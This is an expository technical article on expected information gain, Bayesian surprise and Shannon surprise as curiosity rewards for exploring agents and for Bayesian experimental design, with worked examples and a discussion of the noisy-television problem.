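# Expected information gain and Bayesian surprise as curiosity rewards for choosing experiments

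## Background: curiosity rewards, Bayesian updating and the noisy television

Expected information gain and Bayesian surprise measure how much an agent learns from an experiment. Both represent the agent's beliefs as probabilities. Bayesian surprise measures how far an observed outcome moved those beliefs, and expected information gain is the average movement the agent predicts before it runs the experiment. Statisticians use expected information gain to plan measurements. Machine learning researchers use both as curiosity rewards, which are numbers a program receives for learning about its surroundings, whether or not it completes a task. Much of their appeal is that in principle random noise yields no reward, whereas it can trap an agent that uses a simpler curiosity reward.

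### Agents that choose their own experiments

In this literature, an experiment is anything with a part the agent controls and a result it cannot fully predict. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) calls the controllable part the design and the result the outcome. The term covers more than laboratory work. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) counts placing a sensor network, routing an aircraft that carries instruments, and running a computationally intensive simulation whose output calibrates a less intensive one. For a robot or a game-playing program, each action is the design of a small experiment, and whatever the agent observes next is the outcome.

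Most such programs learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. An expert usually writes the reward for the specific task, such as the score in a game. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, call this an extrinsic reward and note that learning mostly fails when such rewards are rare in the environment. This is because an agent that starts by acting at random has nothing to learn from until it happens to reach a reward, and if the only reward is at the exit of a maze, it may never get there.

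A common answer is to add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total reward at time $t$ as

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i},$$

where $r_t^{e}$ is the extrinsic reward, $r_t^{i}$ the intrinsic one, and $\beta$ a weight that balances them. With no extrinsic reward in sight, the agent still has a reason to prefer one action to another. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, compared such a learner to a scientist choosing experiments or a baby choosing toys: it has to select its data as well as analyse them. How well it selects depends on the formula behind $r_t^{i}$.

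### Beliefs and how data change them

Suppose a box has one button and a lamp that flashes green or red at each press. There are two types of box, which look alike. Type A flashes green on 80% of presses and type B on 20%. An agent that does not know which type it has might begin by assigning each type a probability of 0.5. This starting distribution is the **prior**.

The **likelihood** is the model's statement of how probable each outcome is, given the unknowns and the experiment. Here the only unknown is the type of box, so the likelihood of green is 0.8 for type A and 0.2 for type B. When the agent presses the button and sees a flash, Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the **posterior**, the updated beliefs:

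$$p(\theta \mid y, \xi) = \frac{p(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta, \xi)}{p(y \mid \xi)}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown, $\xi$ is the design and $y$ is the outcome. The denominator is the probability the agent assigned to the outcome beforehand, averaged over its hypotheses. For a green flash, the calculation is as follows.

| Type of box | Prior | Likelihood of green | Prior × likelihood | Posterior after green |
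|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The posterior then becomes the prior for the next press. In *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, the astronomer Thomas Loredo regards this as one of the main reasons Bayesian methods suit sequential experiments, since the agent carries all of its remaining uncertainty into the next choice.

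Two further quantities put numbers on beliefs and on changes in them. **Entropy** measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when one possibility has probability 1, and it is largest when all possibilities are equally likely. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The agent's prior over the two types has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and its posterior after one green flash has an entropy of 0.500 nats.

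The **Kullback-Leibler divergence** compares two distributions. For a move from prior $p$ to posterior $q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The green flash gives $0.8 \log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 \log(0.2/0.5)$, or 0.193 nats. This equals the fall in entropy only because the prior was even. If the next flash is red, the beliefs return to 0.5 and 0.5 and entropy rises by 0.193 nats, but the divergence for this second step is still positive, at 0.223 nats. An outcome can therefore change an agent's beliefs a good deal while leaving it less certain, and a designer who wants to reward learning has to decide how to treat that case.

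Real problems have many more unknowns, and the investigator does not care about all of them. Nuisance parameters are unknowns that the investigator must include in the model to interpret the data but did not run the experiment to learn. Loredo gives the examples of a background count rate and an uncertain detector efficiency. In the box example, if a camera misread the lamp at some unknown rate, that rate would be a nuisance parameter. The agent would keep joint beliefs about the misreading rate and the type of box, then sum over the misreading rate when it reports on the type.

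### Noise that stays and uncertainty that shrinks

Suppose the agent presses the button ten times and sees eight greens and two reds. Each green multiplies the odds in favour of type A by four and each red divides them by four, so the odds are now 4,096 to 1. The entropy of the agent's beliefs about the type has dropped to about 0.002 nats, so the agent has almost nothing left to learn from the button.

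The next flash is still hard to predict, though. Before the first press, the agent expected green with probability 0.5, and the entropy of that prediction was 0.693 nats. Now it expects green with a probability very close to 0.8, and the entropy is 0.500 nats, which further presses will not reduce.

The remaining 0.500 nats are irreducible noise, which many authors call aleatoric uncertainty. This is randomness in outcomes that would persist even if the agent knew every unknown in its model. The ten presses removed reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty, which concerns the unknowns themselves and which data can shrink. Hou and colleagues give sensor noise as a typical irreducible case, and they regard telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart in practice as extremely difficult. Part of the difficulty is that the boundary depends on the model. If the lamp followed a long repeating sequence,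 an agent whose model contained only the two green rates would treat the whole pattern as noise.

### From a warning in 1991 to a television in a maze

The earliest artificial curiosity rewards did not separate the two. In work that Schmidhuber first published in 1990, a controller chose actions while a second module, the world model, predicted what the controller would observe next. The controller earned reward whenever the prediction and observation disagreed. Schmidhuber expected this to produce boredom as well as curiosity. The controller would seek situations that the world model predicted badly, the model would improve by training on them, the reward would disappear, and the controller would move on.

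Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out that rewarding a controller for its world model's prediction errors fails in an environment with random elements. The controller will settle on the parts that are "inherently unpredictable", where the model keeps making errors and earning reward although it has nothing left to learn. Looking back, Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, attributes this failure to the 1990 scheme's optimistic assumption that the predictor will improve wherever its error is high. The assumption is false when the errors come from randomness or when the predictor lacks the computing power to learn the pattern.

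The 1991 remedy was to reward improvement in the world model's predictions instead of their error. An additional network learned to estimate how reliable those predictions were, and the controller's reward was the change in that estimate. Under steady noise, the predictions stay equally unreliable, so the estimate stops changing and there is no lasting reward. Schmidhuber tested the idea in a two-dimensional world with 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The world model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The experiment did not include the older error-seeking reward, so it does not show how badly that reward would have done in the same world.

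The screen example came later, in the 2007 paper, where Schmidhuber described an agent sitting in front of a display of white noise. The noise carries a lot of information in the sense used in communication theory, but it contains no regularity to discover. The paper compares this agent with one that stays in the dark, where everything is perfectly predictable. A sensible curiosity reward should encourage neither behavior.

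By 2018 researchers called the problem the noisy TV, but it was still mostly a thought experiment. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a noisy TV in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their main study ran agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The reward was of the 1990 kind. A neural network predicted a compressed description of the next image, and the agent earned the squared error of the prediction. Up to constants, this error is the Shannon surprise of the image (the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what it then saw) for a model with Gaussian noise of fixed size. The reward worked better than the 1991 warning might suggest. With one way of compressing the images, curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and Burda and colleagues saw no sign of agents stuck on noise.

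So they designed an environment to illustrate the fault. They based it on a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms that they had already used to test curiosity alongside a rare task reward. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forwards, turn its view 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned +1 and everything else earned 0. Agents with only this reward never found the goal. Agents that also received the curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

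Then the experimenters put a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which switched the television to a random channel. Each switch produced an image that the agent could not predict, so it earned a curiosity reward. Burda and colleagues report that the television "drastically slows down learning" under both of the image descriptions they tried, although in long runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. The evidence consists of curves of performance in the maze, averaged over three runs unless otherwise stated. The curves show that the television hurt performance, but not how long agents spent in front of it.

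The paper's explanation applies beyond the maze. If transitions are random, even an agent with a perfect model expects a reward equal to the entropy of the transition, so it seeks the transitions with the highest entropy. In the box example, the expected reward is 0.500 nats per press and never declines. Burda and colleagues add that a predictable process can have the same effect if a poor learning algorithm, a model too simple for the environment or a partial view of the scene makes it look random.

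Later work with neural networks produced a range of remedies, but Hou and colleagues still described robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem in 2025. They argue that most existing methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or a lot of data before they can filter out the noise, and that the agent wastes its early exploration in the meantime.

### Lindley's measure and the design of experiments

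Statisticians had studied how to choose experiments for much longer, though not in terms of curiosity. Huan and colleagues recount that the early twentieth-century work of Ronald Fisher and others grew out of agricultural trials, where a good design made a hypothesis test as sensitive as possible. Abraham Wald formally defined the efficiency of a design in 1943.

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Dennis Lindley (1956) applied Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication to a prior over the unknown parameters, and valued an experiment by what it would add to existing knowledge. His stated aim was "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", which is well suited to an agent with no task reward. An experiment's value generally depends on the investigator's prior, so two investigators with different priors can rank the same pair of experiments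 differently, though Lindley found some pairs that one can compare without any prior.

In 1972 Lindley made the measure part of a wider theory in which the experimenter assigns a utility to each possible result and picks the design with the highest expected utility. Information is one of several utilities the experimenter could use. Loredo argues that it suits the physical sciences, where a study usually aims to report what the data imply rather than to settle a practical decision. Loredo's method repeats a cycle of observation, inference and design. Loredo tried it on simulated data for measuring the orbit of a planet around another star and for locating a hidden object such as a buried landmine.

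Computational demands held the field back for decades. To score one candidate experiment, the investigator has to average over everything unknown and over all the data the experiment might produce, then repeat the work for each rival candidate. Huan and colleagues judge that information-based criteria were largely out of reach half a century ago and have become feasible with better computers and algorithms. Lindley's quantity, now called expected information gain, is the standard objective in Bayesian experimental design, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) still starts from it. Rainforth and colleagues list applications in psychology, physics, neuroscience and engineering. They also concede that the method works only as well as the model matches the process that generates the data, a limitation that better computers will not remove. Where nobody can build an accurate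 model, a rule of thumb may do better.

Schmidhuber's 2005 account connects the two histories by describing the 1991 reward for improvement as an attempt to maximise information gain and by citing the statistical literature on optimal experiments. In the box example, an agent rewarded for changes in its beliefs about the type will have earned almost all the reward it can after ten presses, however much the lamp keeps flickering.

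To build such an agent, a designer has to choose which quantity to reward, state what is unknown, and describe how outcomes vary when the unknowns are fixed. At least one hypothesis in the model should be close to the truth. The designer then has to compute the score approximately, or use a language model to represent the beliefs, and test the finished agent near a real source of noise. A mistake in any of these steps can make the agent seek out noise again, as with the noisy television. For instance, if the agent's model allowed the box to change type between presses, each flash would be new evidence about the current type, and the agent could keep pressing the button indefinitely.

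## Choosing the quantity to reward: Shannon surprise, Bayesian surprise or expected information gain

Before an experiment $\xi$, the agent gives each possible outcome $y$ a probability $p(y \mid \xi)$, which is the denominator of Bayes' rule. A designer can base the reward on this probability alone or on how the outcome changes the agent's beliefs. Only a reward based on changes in belief can distinguish outcomes that teach the agent something from outcomes that are unpredictable because of noise.

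### Definitions

Shannon surprise is the negative log probability that the agent gave to the outcome it then saw:

$$S(y, \xi) = -\log p(y \mid \xi).$$

An outcome with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of Shannon surprise, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10 bits. The Shannon surprise that the agent expects before the experiment is the predictive entropy, $H[p(y \mid \xi)]$. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* calls the negative log probability the oldest way to quantify how predictable an event is, and lists uses in research on music, speech and text.

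Bayesian surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior:

$$B(y, \xi) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid y, \xi) \log \frac{p(\theta \mid y, \xi)}{p(\theta)}.$$

The computer scientists Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed Bayesian surprise as a general theory of surprise. In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, they suggest a unit called the "wow", which corresponds to a doubling of one model's probability. They also argue that theirs is the only consistent definition of surprise under minimal assumptions. *Novelty or Surprise?* accepts that the measure captures typical features of surprise but doubts that it is the only Bayesian account, or the best.

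The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) reverses the order used here, putting the old beliefs first. For the first green flash of the lamp in the background section, the reversed order gives 0.223 nats instead of 0.193. It also gives an infinite value whenever an outcome rules out a hypothesis that the agent had thought possible. Only the order used here has an average equal to the standard measure of information.

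That average is the expected information gain, or EIG:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \sum_y p(y \mid \xi)\, B(y, \xi).$$

It equals the mutual information between the unknowns and the outcome.

### Separating what the agent learns from noise

A short derivation shows how the three quantities fit together. Bayes' rule says that the posterior divided by the prior equals the likelihood divided by the prediction:

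$$\frac{p(\theta \mid y, \xi)}{p(\theta)} = \frac{p(y \mid \theta, \xi)}{p(y \mid \xi)}.$$

Take the logarithm of both sides and average over $\theta$ with the posterior probabilities as weights. The left side becomes the Bayesian surprise. Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{-\log p(y \mid \xi)}_{\text{Shannon surprise}} = B(y, \xi) + \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid y, \xi)\,\bigl[-\log p(y \mid \theta, \xi)\bigr].$$

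The last term measures how improbable the outcome still is under the hypotheses the agent now favours. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* uses the same identity in a model of human arousal and calls this term perceived uncertainty. When outcomes are discrete, the term cannot be negative, so an outcome's Bayesian surprise never exceeds its Shannon surprise.

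Now average over the outcomes, weighting each by its predicted probability. The result is the entropy decomposition:

$$\underbrace{H[p(y \mid \xi)]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \mathrm{EIG}(\xi) + \underbrace{\sum_\theta p(\theta)\, H[p(y \mid \theta, \xi)]}_{\text{average entropy with the unknowns known}}.$$

The final term is the irreducible noise under the agent's model. For the first press of the lamp's button, the predictive entropy is 0.693 nats, made up of 0.193 nats of expected information gain and 0.500 nats of noise.

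A reward for prediction error corresponds to the left side of the equation, so it includes the noise term, which was large for the television in Burda and colleagues' maze. A reward equal to the EIG excludes that term.

There is another way to write the EIG, which John Aslanides derives in the thesis *AIXIjs* (2017):

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(y \mid \theta, \xi) \,\|\, p(y \mid \xi)\bigr).$$

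Each term compares one hypothesis's prediction with the average prediction. An experiment therefore scores well when plausible hypotheses disagree about what will happen. If they all make the same prediction, the score is zero, however random the outcome.

### Two coins with the same predictive entropy

Suppose the agent can toss either of two coins. It knows that the first is fair. The second lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent considers the two cases equally likely. It therefore predicts heads with probability 0.5 for each coin, so each has a predictive entropy of 1 bit.

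Tossing the fair coin teaches the agent nothing, because the agent is already certain that it is fair. If the other coin lands heads, the agent's probability that this coin favours heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The Bayesian surprise is $0.9 \log_2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \log_2(0.1/0.5)$, or 0.53 bits. Tails gives the same figure by symmetry, so the EIG is also 0.53 bits.

The table adds a fair die and a coin that has either two heads or two tails. All figures are in bits.

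| Object | Predictive entropy | Average entropy with the unknowns known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin the agent knows is fair | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Coin with heads probability 0.9 or 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Die the agent knows is fair | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0 |
| Coin with two heads or two tails | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

An agent rewarded with Shannon surprise has no reason to favor any one coin, but it prefers the die to all of them and would keep rolling it indefinitely. An agent that chooses by EIG would toss the two-headed or two-tailed coin once, which reveals which of the two it is, and then move on to the biased coin. The EIG of the biased coin falls to 0.21 bits after one toss and continues to fall on average as the agent learns which way the coin is biased.

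Adding Shannon surprise to a measure of learning means that noise is rewarded again. *Balancing New Against Old Information* defines a "raw surprise" that is the sum of Shannon surprise and its own reversed version of Bayesian surprise. The sum may suit the paper's purpose, which is to study how surprise should affect learning, but as a curiosity reward it would give 1 bit for every toss of the fair coin.

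### Scoring before and after the experiment

The EIG depends only on the model and the prior, so the agent can compute it before running any experiment and use it to rank the candidates. Bayesian surprise also depends on the outcome, so the agent can use it only to score an experiment it has already run.

Some decisions require expected information gain because the agent must make them before it sees the data. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp that normally pursues its task reward. At each decision, it also estimates how much information it could gain over the next stretch of time. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the agent explores for a while. Otherwise, it continues with the task.

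Bayesian surprise suits an agent that learns from experience which actions to repeat. Such an agent needs only a reward after each action, without considering every outcome that might have occurred. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 curiosity rewards for agents of this kind. Each action drew a number from its own source, and a separate learner tried to predict that number. A source could be easy to predict, have a drifting average, or be unlearnable.

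Linke and colleagues found that simple rewards for the amount of learning, including Bayesian surprise, could produce useful behavior, provided each learner could raise its own learning rate when progress was possible and lower it when it was not. This matters because their update rule moves each estimate by the learning rate times the latest prediction error. If the rate is fixed and the source is noisy, the errors never stop and the estimate keeps moving. A reward meant to measure learning by that movement will then also reward noise.

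A designer might instead reward the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Before the experiment this makes no difference, because the expected fall in entropy equals the EIG. After a single outcome, however, the fall in entropy can be negative while the Bayesian surprise is positive, as happened when the lamp flashed red after a green flash. The next table compares that case with a second green flash, with scores in nats.

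| Second flash | Predicted probability | Bayesian surprise | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.68 | 0.081 | 0.277 |
| Red | 0.32 | 0.223 | −0.193 |
| Average by predicted probability | | 0.126 | 0.126 |

Green earns more under the entropy score because it confirms what the agent already suspected, while red earns more under Bayesian surprise because it makes the agent reconsider.

The average Bayesian surprise equals the average fall in entropy only if outcomes occur as often as the agent predicts. Suppose the green flash was misleading and the box is actually type B, so red appears on 80% of presses. The average Bayesian surprise of the second press is then 0.195 nats, while entropy rises by an average of 0.099 nats. If the agent learns from realised reward and is rewarded for reducing entropy, it loses reward, on average, for pressing the button and finding its mistake. Bayesian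 surprise is the better choice for such an agent, although a planner that uses only averages computed from its own model can use either score.

### Rare outcomes and television snow

Suppose the biased coin lands on its edge once in a thousand tosses, whichever side it favours. The Shannon surprise of an edge landing is about 10 bits, roughly ten times that of an ordinary toss. The Bayesian surprise is zero, because an edge landing is equally likely under every hypothesis and so leaves their probabilities unchanged.

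Itti and Baldi use a similar case, data that are very improbable under both of two hypotheses, to criticise systems that direct attention to outliers. They conclude that such data carry very little surprise. *Novelty or Surprise?* repeats the example and questions whether it matches how animals become surprised. The conclusion holds only if the two small probabilities are nearly equal, a condition that both descriptions omit. If the edge landing had a probability of 1 in 1,000 under one hypothesis and 1 in 100,000 under the other, a single occurrence would shift even odds to 100 to 1. Its Bayesian surprise would be 0.92 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for a choice between two equally likely hypotheses.

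The same reasoning explains Itti and Baldi's best-known example, which Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016) retell in detail in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*. A viewer switches on a television expecting one of the usual channels and sees snow, the flickering random dots of an untuned screen. The first frames are surprising in both senses, because the viewer had given snow a low probability and seeing it shifts the viewer's beliefs sharply towards a fault in the set.

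If the television snow continues, the viewer soon expects it, and further frames don't change the viewer's beliefs. Each frame is still a new random arrangement of dots, so its Shannon surprise stays very high. Itti and Baldi call snow "in the long term the most boring of all television programs", although it carries the most Shannon information. Their journal article, *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2009), concludes that data, however rare, are surprising only if they substantially affect the observer's beliefs.

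Zarcone and colleagues add that the result depends on how the viewer divides up the possibilities. A switch from CNN to the BBC is a small surprise to someone who knows English-language television. A viewer who understands neither channel may group both as foreign television and find the switch hardly surprising at all.

Itti and Baldi also tested whether Bayesian surprise predicts where people look. They recorded the eye movements of eight people aged 23 to 32 as they watched video clips. The 50 clips showed crowded outdoor scenes, video games and television broadcasts, and lasted more than 25 minutes in total. Four people watched each clip, and the researchers analysed 10,192 saccades, the rapid jumps of the eye from one point to another.

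A computer program assigned a surprise value to every part of every frame. It ran small patches of the image through 72 detectors for features such as color, orientation and motion, then measured how far each new frame shifted its beliefs about the patches. The researchers compared the values where people's eyes landed with those at random points. They did the same for five other measures. Three described the still image, and the other two tracked motion and visual outliers.

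More than 72% of saccades went to places more surprising than average. The figure rose to 84% for places that all four viewers of a clip chose at the same time. Surprise separated the places people looked at from random ones nearly 20% better than the outlier measure, the second-best measure, and 60% better than the best measure of the still image. A shower of randomly colored pixels kept activating the program's feature detectors but quickly became unsurprising.

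The study supports Bayesian surprise as a predictor of gaze in everyday video. It is weaker evidence against Shannon surprise, because the entropy measure it used described the variety of pixel values within one patch of a still image, not the improbability of a new frame given the earlier ones. A direct test would have computed both kinds of surprise from the same model of the patches.

### Knowledge-seeking agents in a grid

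Theorists have compared the two kinds of reward in agents whose only goal is to learn. In 2011 Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposed one such agent as an alternative to AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward using Bayesian beliefs over a very broad class of possible environments. Orseau's agent needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world optimally.

Aslanides and colleagues survey two versions of this agent. The Shannon agent's reward is the Shannon surprise of each observation, and the Square agent's reward is the negative of the observation's predicted probability. Both rewards are higher for less probable observations, and both agents plan for high entropy.

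This works in a deterministic world if every hypothesis in the agent's model also predicts each observation with certainty. If the agent gives an observation a probability below 1, at least one hypothesis must have predicted something else, and the observation refutes it, so surprise is always a sign of learning. In a random world, surprise can occur without learning, and a sufficiently varied source of noise will hold both agents' attention.

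In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) designed a replacement agent for random environments, called KL-KSA after the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They proved that it does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions, even those it does not take. It also avoids traps it could not escape. Aslanides and colleagues define the agent's reward as the fall in the entropy of its beliefs. The reward for a single observation can therefore be negative, but the agent plans using the average reward over possible observations, which is the expected information gain.

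Aslanides put the three agents into a simulated maze on a 10-by-10 grid. In the experiment "Hooked on noise", a tile next to the starting position produced random observations from a set large enough to make each one less probable than anything the agent expected to find by exploring. The Shannon and Square agents stopped exploring to watch the tile, while the KL agent explored normally.

The result matches the theory, but the experiment favoured the KL agent. Watching the tile did not change the agent's beliefs, so every hypothesis in its model must have given the tile's observations the same probabilities. In effect, the model treated the tile as noise from the start. If the agent had been uncertain about how the tile behaved, watching it would have had some expected information gain.

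A separate experiment had no such tile. Its maze contained a dispenser that looked like an empty tile and gave a reward with 75% probability on each step an agent spent there. Aslanides ran each agent with two models. In the location model, the layout was given and only the dispenser's location was uncertain. In the tile model, the agent had independent beliefs about each tile. The table shows the percentage of reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps, as the mean and standard deviation over 50 runs.

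| Agent | Location model | Tile model |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.93 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The KL agent explored most with both models, but for different reasons. With the location model, an agent has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser. The Shannon and Square agents then stay there, because the dispenser's payouts are the only remaining source of randomness. The KL agent expects to learn nothing anywhere, so it breaks ties at random and wanders, which accounts for some of its lead in that column. With the tile model, the KL agent still has more to learn after it finds the dispenser, so it keeps exploring and visits almost every tile.

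The gap between the Shannon and Square agents under the tile model comes partly from planning. The planner has to scale rewards by their possible range, but Shannon surprise has no upper limit, so the programmer must choose one arbitrarily. As the agent revisits an empty tile, the chance of finding a dispenser there shrinks while the reward for finding one grows. Aslanides concludes that the Shannon agent is prone to pursuing these increasingly unlikely finds. The Square agent avoids the problem because its reward always lies between −1 and 0.

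An agent attracted to noise can also score well on a task. With the location model, the Shannon and Square agents collected more payouts than a version of AIXI designed to maximise them, because the maze's only source of noise was also its only source of reward. Aslanides could not explain why the reward-seeking agent did so badly. A high task score is therefore poor evidence that a curiosity reward can handle noise.

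### Where Shannon surprise is good enough

Shannon surprise takes little computation because an agent needs only the probability it gave to what it saw, which many prediction systems already produce. For Bayesian surprise, the agent has to represent its uncertainty about the unknowns and update that uncertainty, and for the EIG it must also average over possible outcomes. With large neural networks, these calculations usually require approximations, such as training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ.

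For an agent with an explicit list of hypotheses, the extra computation may be modest. The planner already goes through the whole list at each simulated step to update the agent's beliefs. Computing the entropy of those beliefs takes one more pass, which should roughly double the work. *AIXIjs* says that the KL agent's planning time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses, but that estimate looks too pessimistic.

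Shannon surprise is easier to compute than Bayesian surprise, and the two are equal when every hypothesis predicts outcomes with certainty, because the leftover term in the identity for a single outcome is then zero. For the coin with two heads or two tails, for example, both scores are 1 bit for the first toss and zero afterwards. Zarcone and colleagues report a similar equivalence from the study of language, where a word's Shannon surprise equals the divergence between a listener's beliefs about the whole utterance before and after the word. A complete utterance fixes every word in it, so knowing the utterance leaves no noise.

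Near-deterministic worlds come close to this case. Much of what happens in an Atari game follows fixed rules, which may be one reason Burda and colleagues' curiosity-driven agents did well there even though they were rewarded for prediction error.

Noise also doesn't distort a ranking by predictive entropy if it is the same for every experiment. Each experiment's predictive entropy is then its EIG plus the same constant, so the experiment with the highest predictive entropy is also the most informative. A designer could therefore rank by predictive entropy alone for an instrument whose measurement error is equally large wherever it points. This shortcut fails when one option is noisier than the rest, as with the television in the maze.

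*Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) notes that Shannon and Bayesian surprise often behave alike in practice. It objects that Shannon surprise confuses improbability with a gain in knowledge, and that under Bayesian surprise, a new observation hardly moves the posterior after a lot of data. With steady noise, this insensitivity makes the reward fade. It becomes a drawback if the world changes, because an agent with firm beliefs gets little reward for the first signs of the change, even though their Shannon surprise may be large.

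Some measures are designed to target such changes directly. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) shows that one of them, Bayes factor surprise, behaves like the difference between an outcome's Shannon surprise under the agent's current beliefs and under its original ones. For the coin that the agent has always known to be fair, the difference is zero, so this measure also gives no reward for steady noise. But with a flat prior, it is indistinguishable from Shannon surprise.

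A designer can therefore reward the agent for Bayesian surprise or EIG and still record Shannon surprise as a diagnostic. If the coin kept landing on its edge, the Bayesian surprise would stay at zero, because both hypotheses give that outcome the same probability. But the Shannon surprise would be about 10 bits each time, and the designer could see from this that something was wrong with both hypotheses.

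## Stating what is unknown: when noise earns nothing and when it pays for ever

Bayesian surprise and EIG both measure changes in belief about $\theta$, the unknowns in the agent's model, so the designer's choice of what $\theta$ contains determines whether noise is rewarded. Even if two agents make identical predictions, the same stream of random data can give one a reward that soon fades and the other a reward that never ends.

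### Measuring one constant many times

Suppose an agent repeatedly weighs a stone on a scale whose readings follow a Gaussian distribution centered on the true weight, with a variance $s^2$ that the agent knows. The only unknown is the weight, and the agent's belief about it is also Gaussian, with variance $v$.

The agent's prediction for the next reading has variance $v + s^2$, because the agent is unsure of the weight and the scale adds scatter. If it knew the weight, the variance would be $s^2$ alone. A Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ has entropy $\tfrac12 \log(2\pi e \sigma^2)$, so the EIG of the next reading is

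$$\tfrac12 \log\bigl(2\pi e (v+s^2)\bigr) - \tfrac12 \log\bigl(2\pi e s^2\bigr) = \tfrac12 \log\left(1 + \frac{v}{s^2}\right).$$

Each reading adds $1/s^2$ to $1/v$, so $v$ shrinks. If $v$ starts at 1 and $s^2$ is 1, then $v$ is $1/(n+1)$ after $n$ readings. The table gives entropy and EIG in nats.

| Reading | $v$ beforehand | Predictive entropy | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1.77 | 0.35 |
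| 2nd | 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.20 |
| 10th | 0.1 | 1.47 | 0.048 |
| 100th | 0.01 | 1.42 | 0.005 |
| 1,000th | 0.001 | 1.42 | 0.0005 |

Predictive entropy settles near 1.42 nats, the entropy of the scale's scatter. An agent rewarded for Shannon surprise would receive about that much per reading for as long as it kept weighing the stone. Changing the unit of weight from grams to milligrams would add 6.9 nats to every entry in the entropy column but would not change the EIG, because the EIG depends only on the ratio of $v$ to $s^2$.

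Noise also makes a source less attractive from the start. With a noise variance of 100 instead of 1, the expected information gain from the first reading is only 0.005 nats. If the agent had two equally unfamiliar stones, one on each scale, it would weigh the stone on the less noisy scale 99 times before the other became equally attractive.

These figures are averages. If the hundredth reading fell three units from the expected value, its Bayesian surprise would be about 0.04 nats, nine times the average for that reading. So an agent that learns from realised rewards will see occasional spikes, but these also shrink as $v$ falls. The expected total over $n$ readings is $\tfrac12 \log(1+n)$, or 2.3 nats after 100 readings and 3.5 after 1,000. It grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit, because the agent can always learn the weight more precisely.

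*Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2023) applies the same formula to simulated robots. The unknown is now the robot's dynamics, the rule that determines its next state from its current state and action, and $v$ is the model's uncertainty about that next state. Summing the formula over every step and state variable gives an upper limit on how much a planned movement can reveal. The sum can exceed the true value because nearby steps provide partly overlapping information. The algorithm seeks movements with a high sum, and Sukhija and colleagues prove that the uncertainty converges to zero for one broad class of models. Their analysis assumes that the noise is Gaussian with a known variance and that the model's error bars are reliable.

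### A proof that the reward fades

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved more generally that the information gain from one more transition converges in probability to zero as the number of observed transitions grows. This means that the chance of a gain above any fixed size tends to zero. In their setting, the next state is an unknown function $f$ of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere. The agent may be uncertain about that variance as well as about $f$.

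The proof requires the prior to give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true process, with distance measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. It also requires that the data can distinguish the true process from anything outside such a neighbourhood, with error rates that shrink exponentially. Under these conditions, a theorem Lorraine Schwartz published in 1965 guarantees that the posterior concentrates on the truth. Once it has, a further observation cannot change it.

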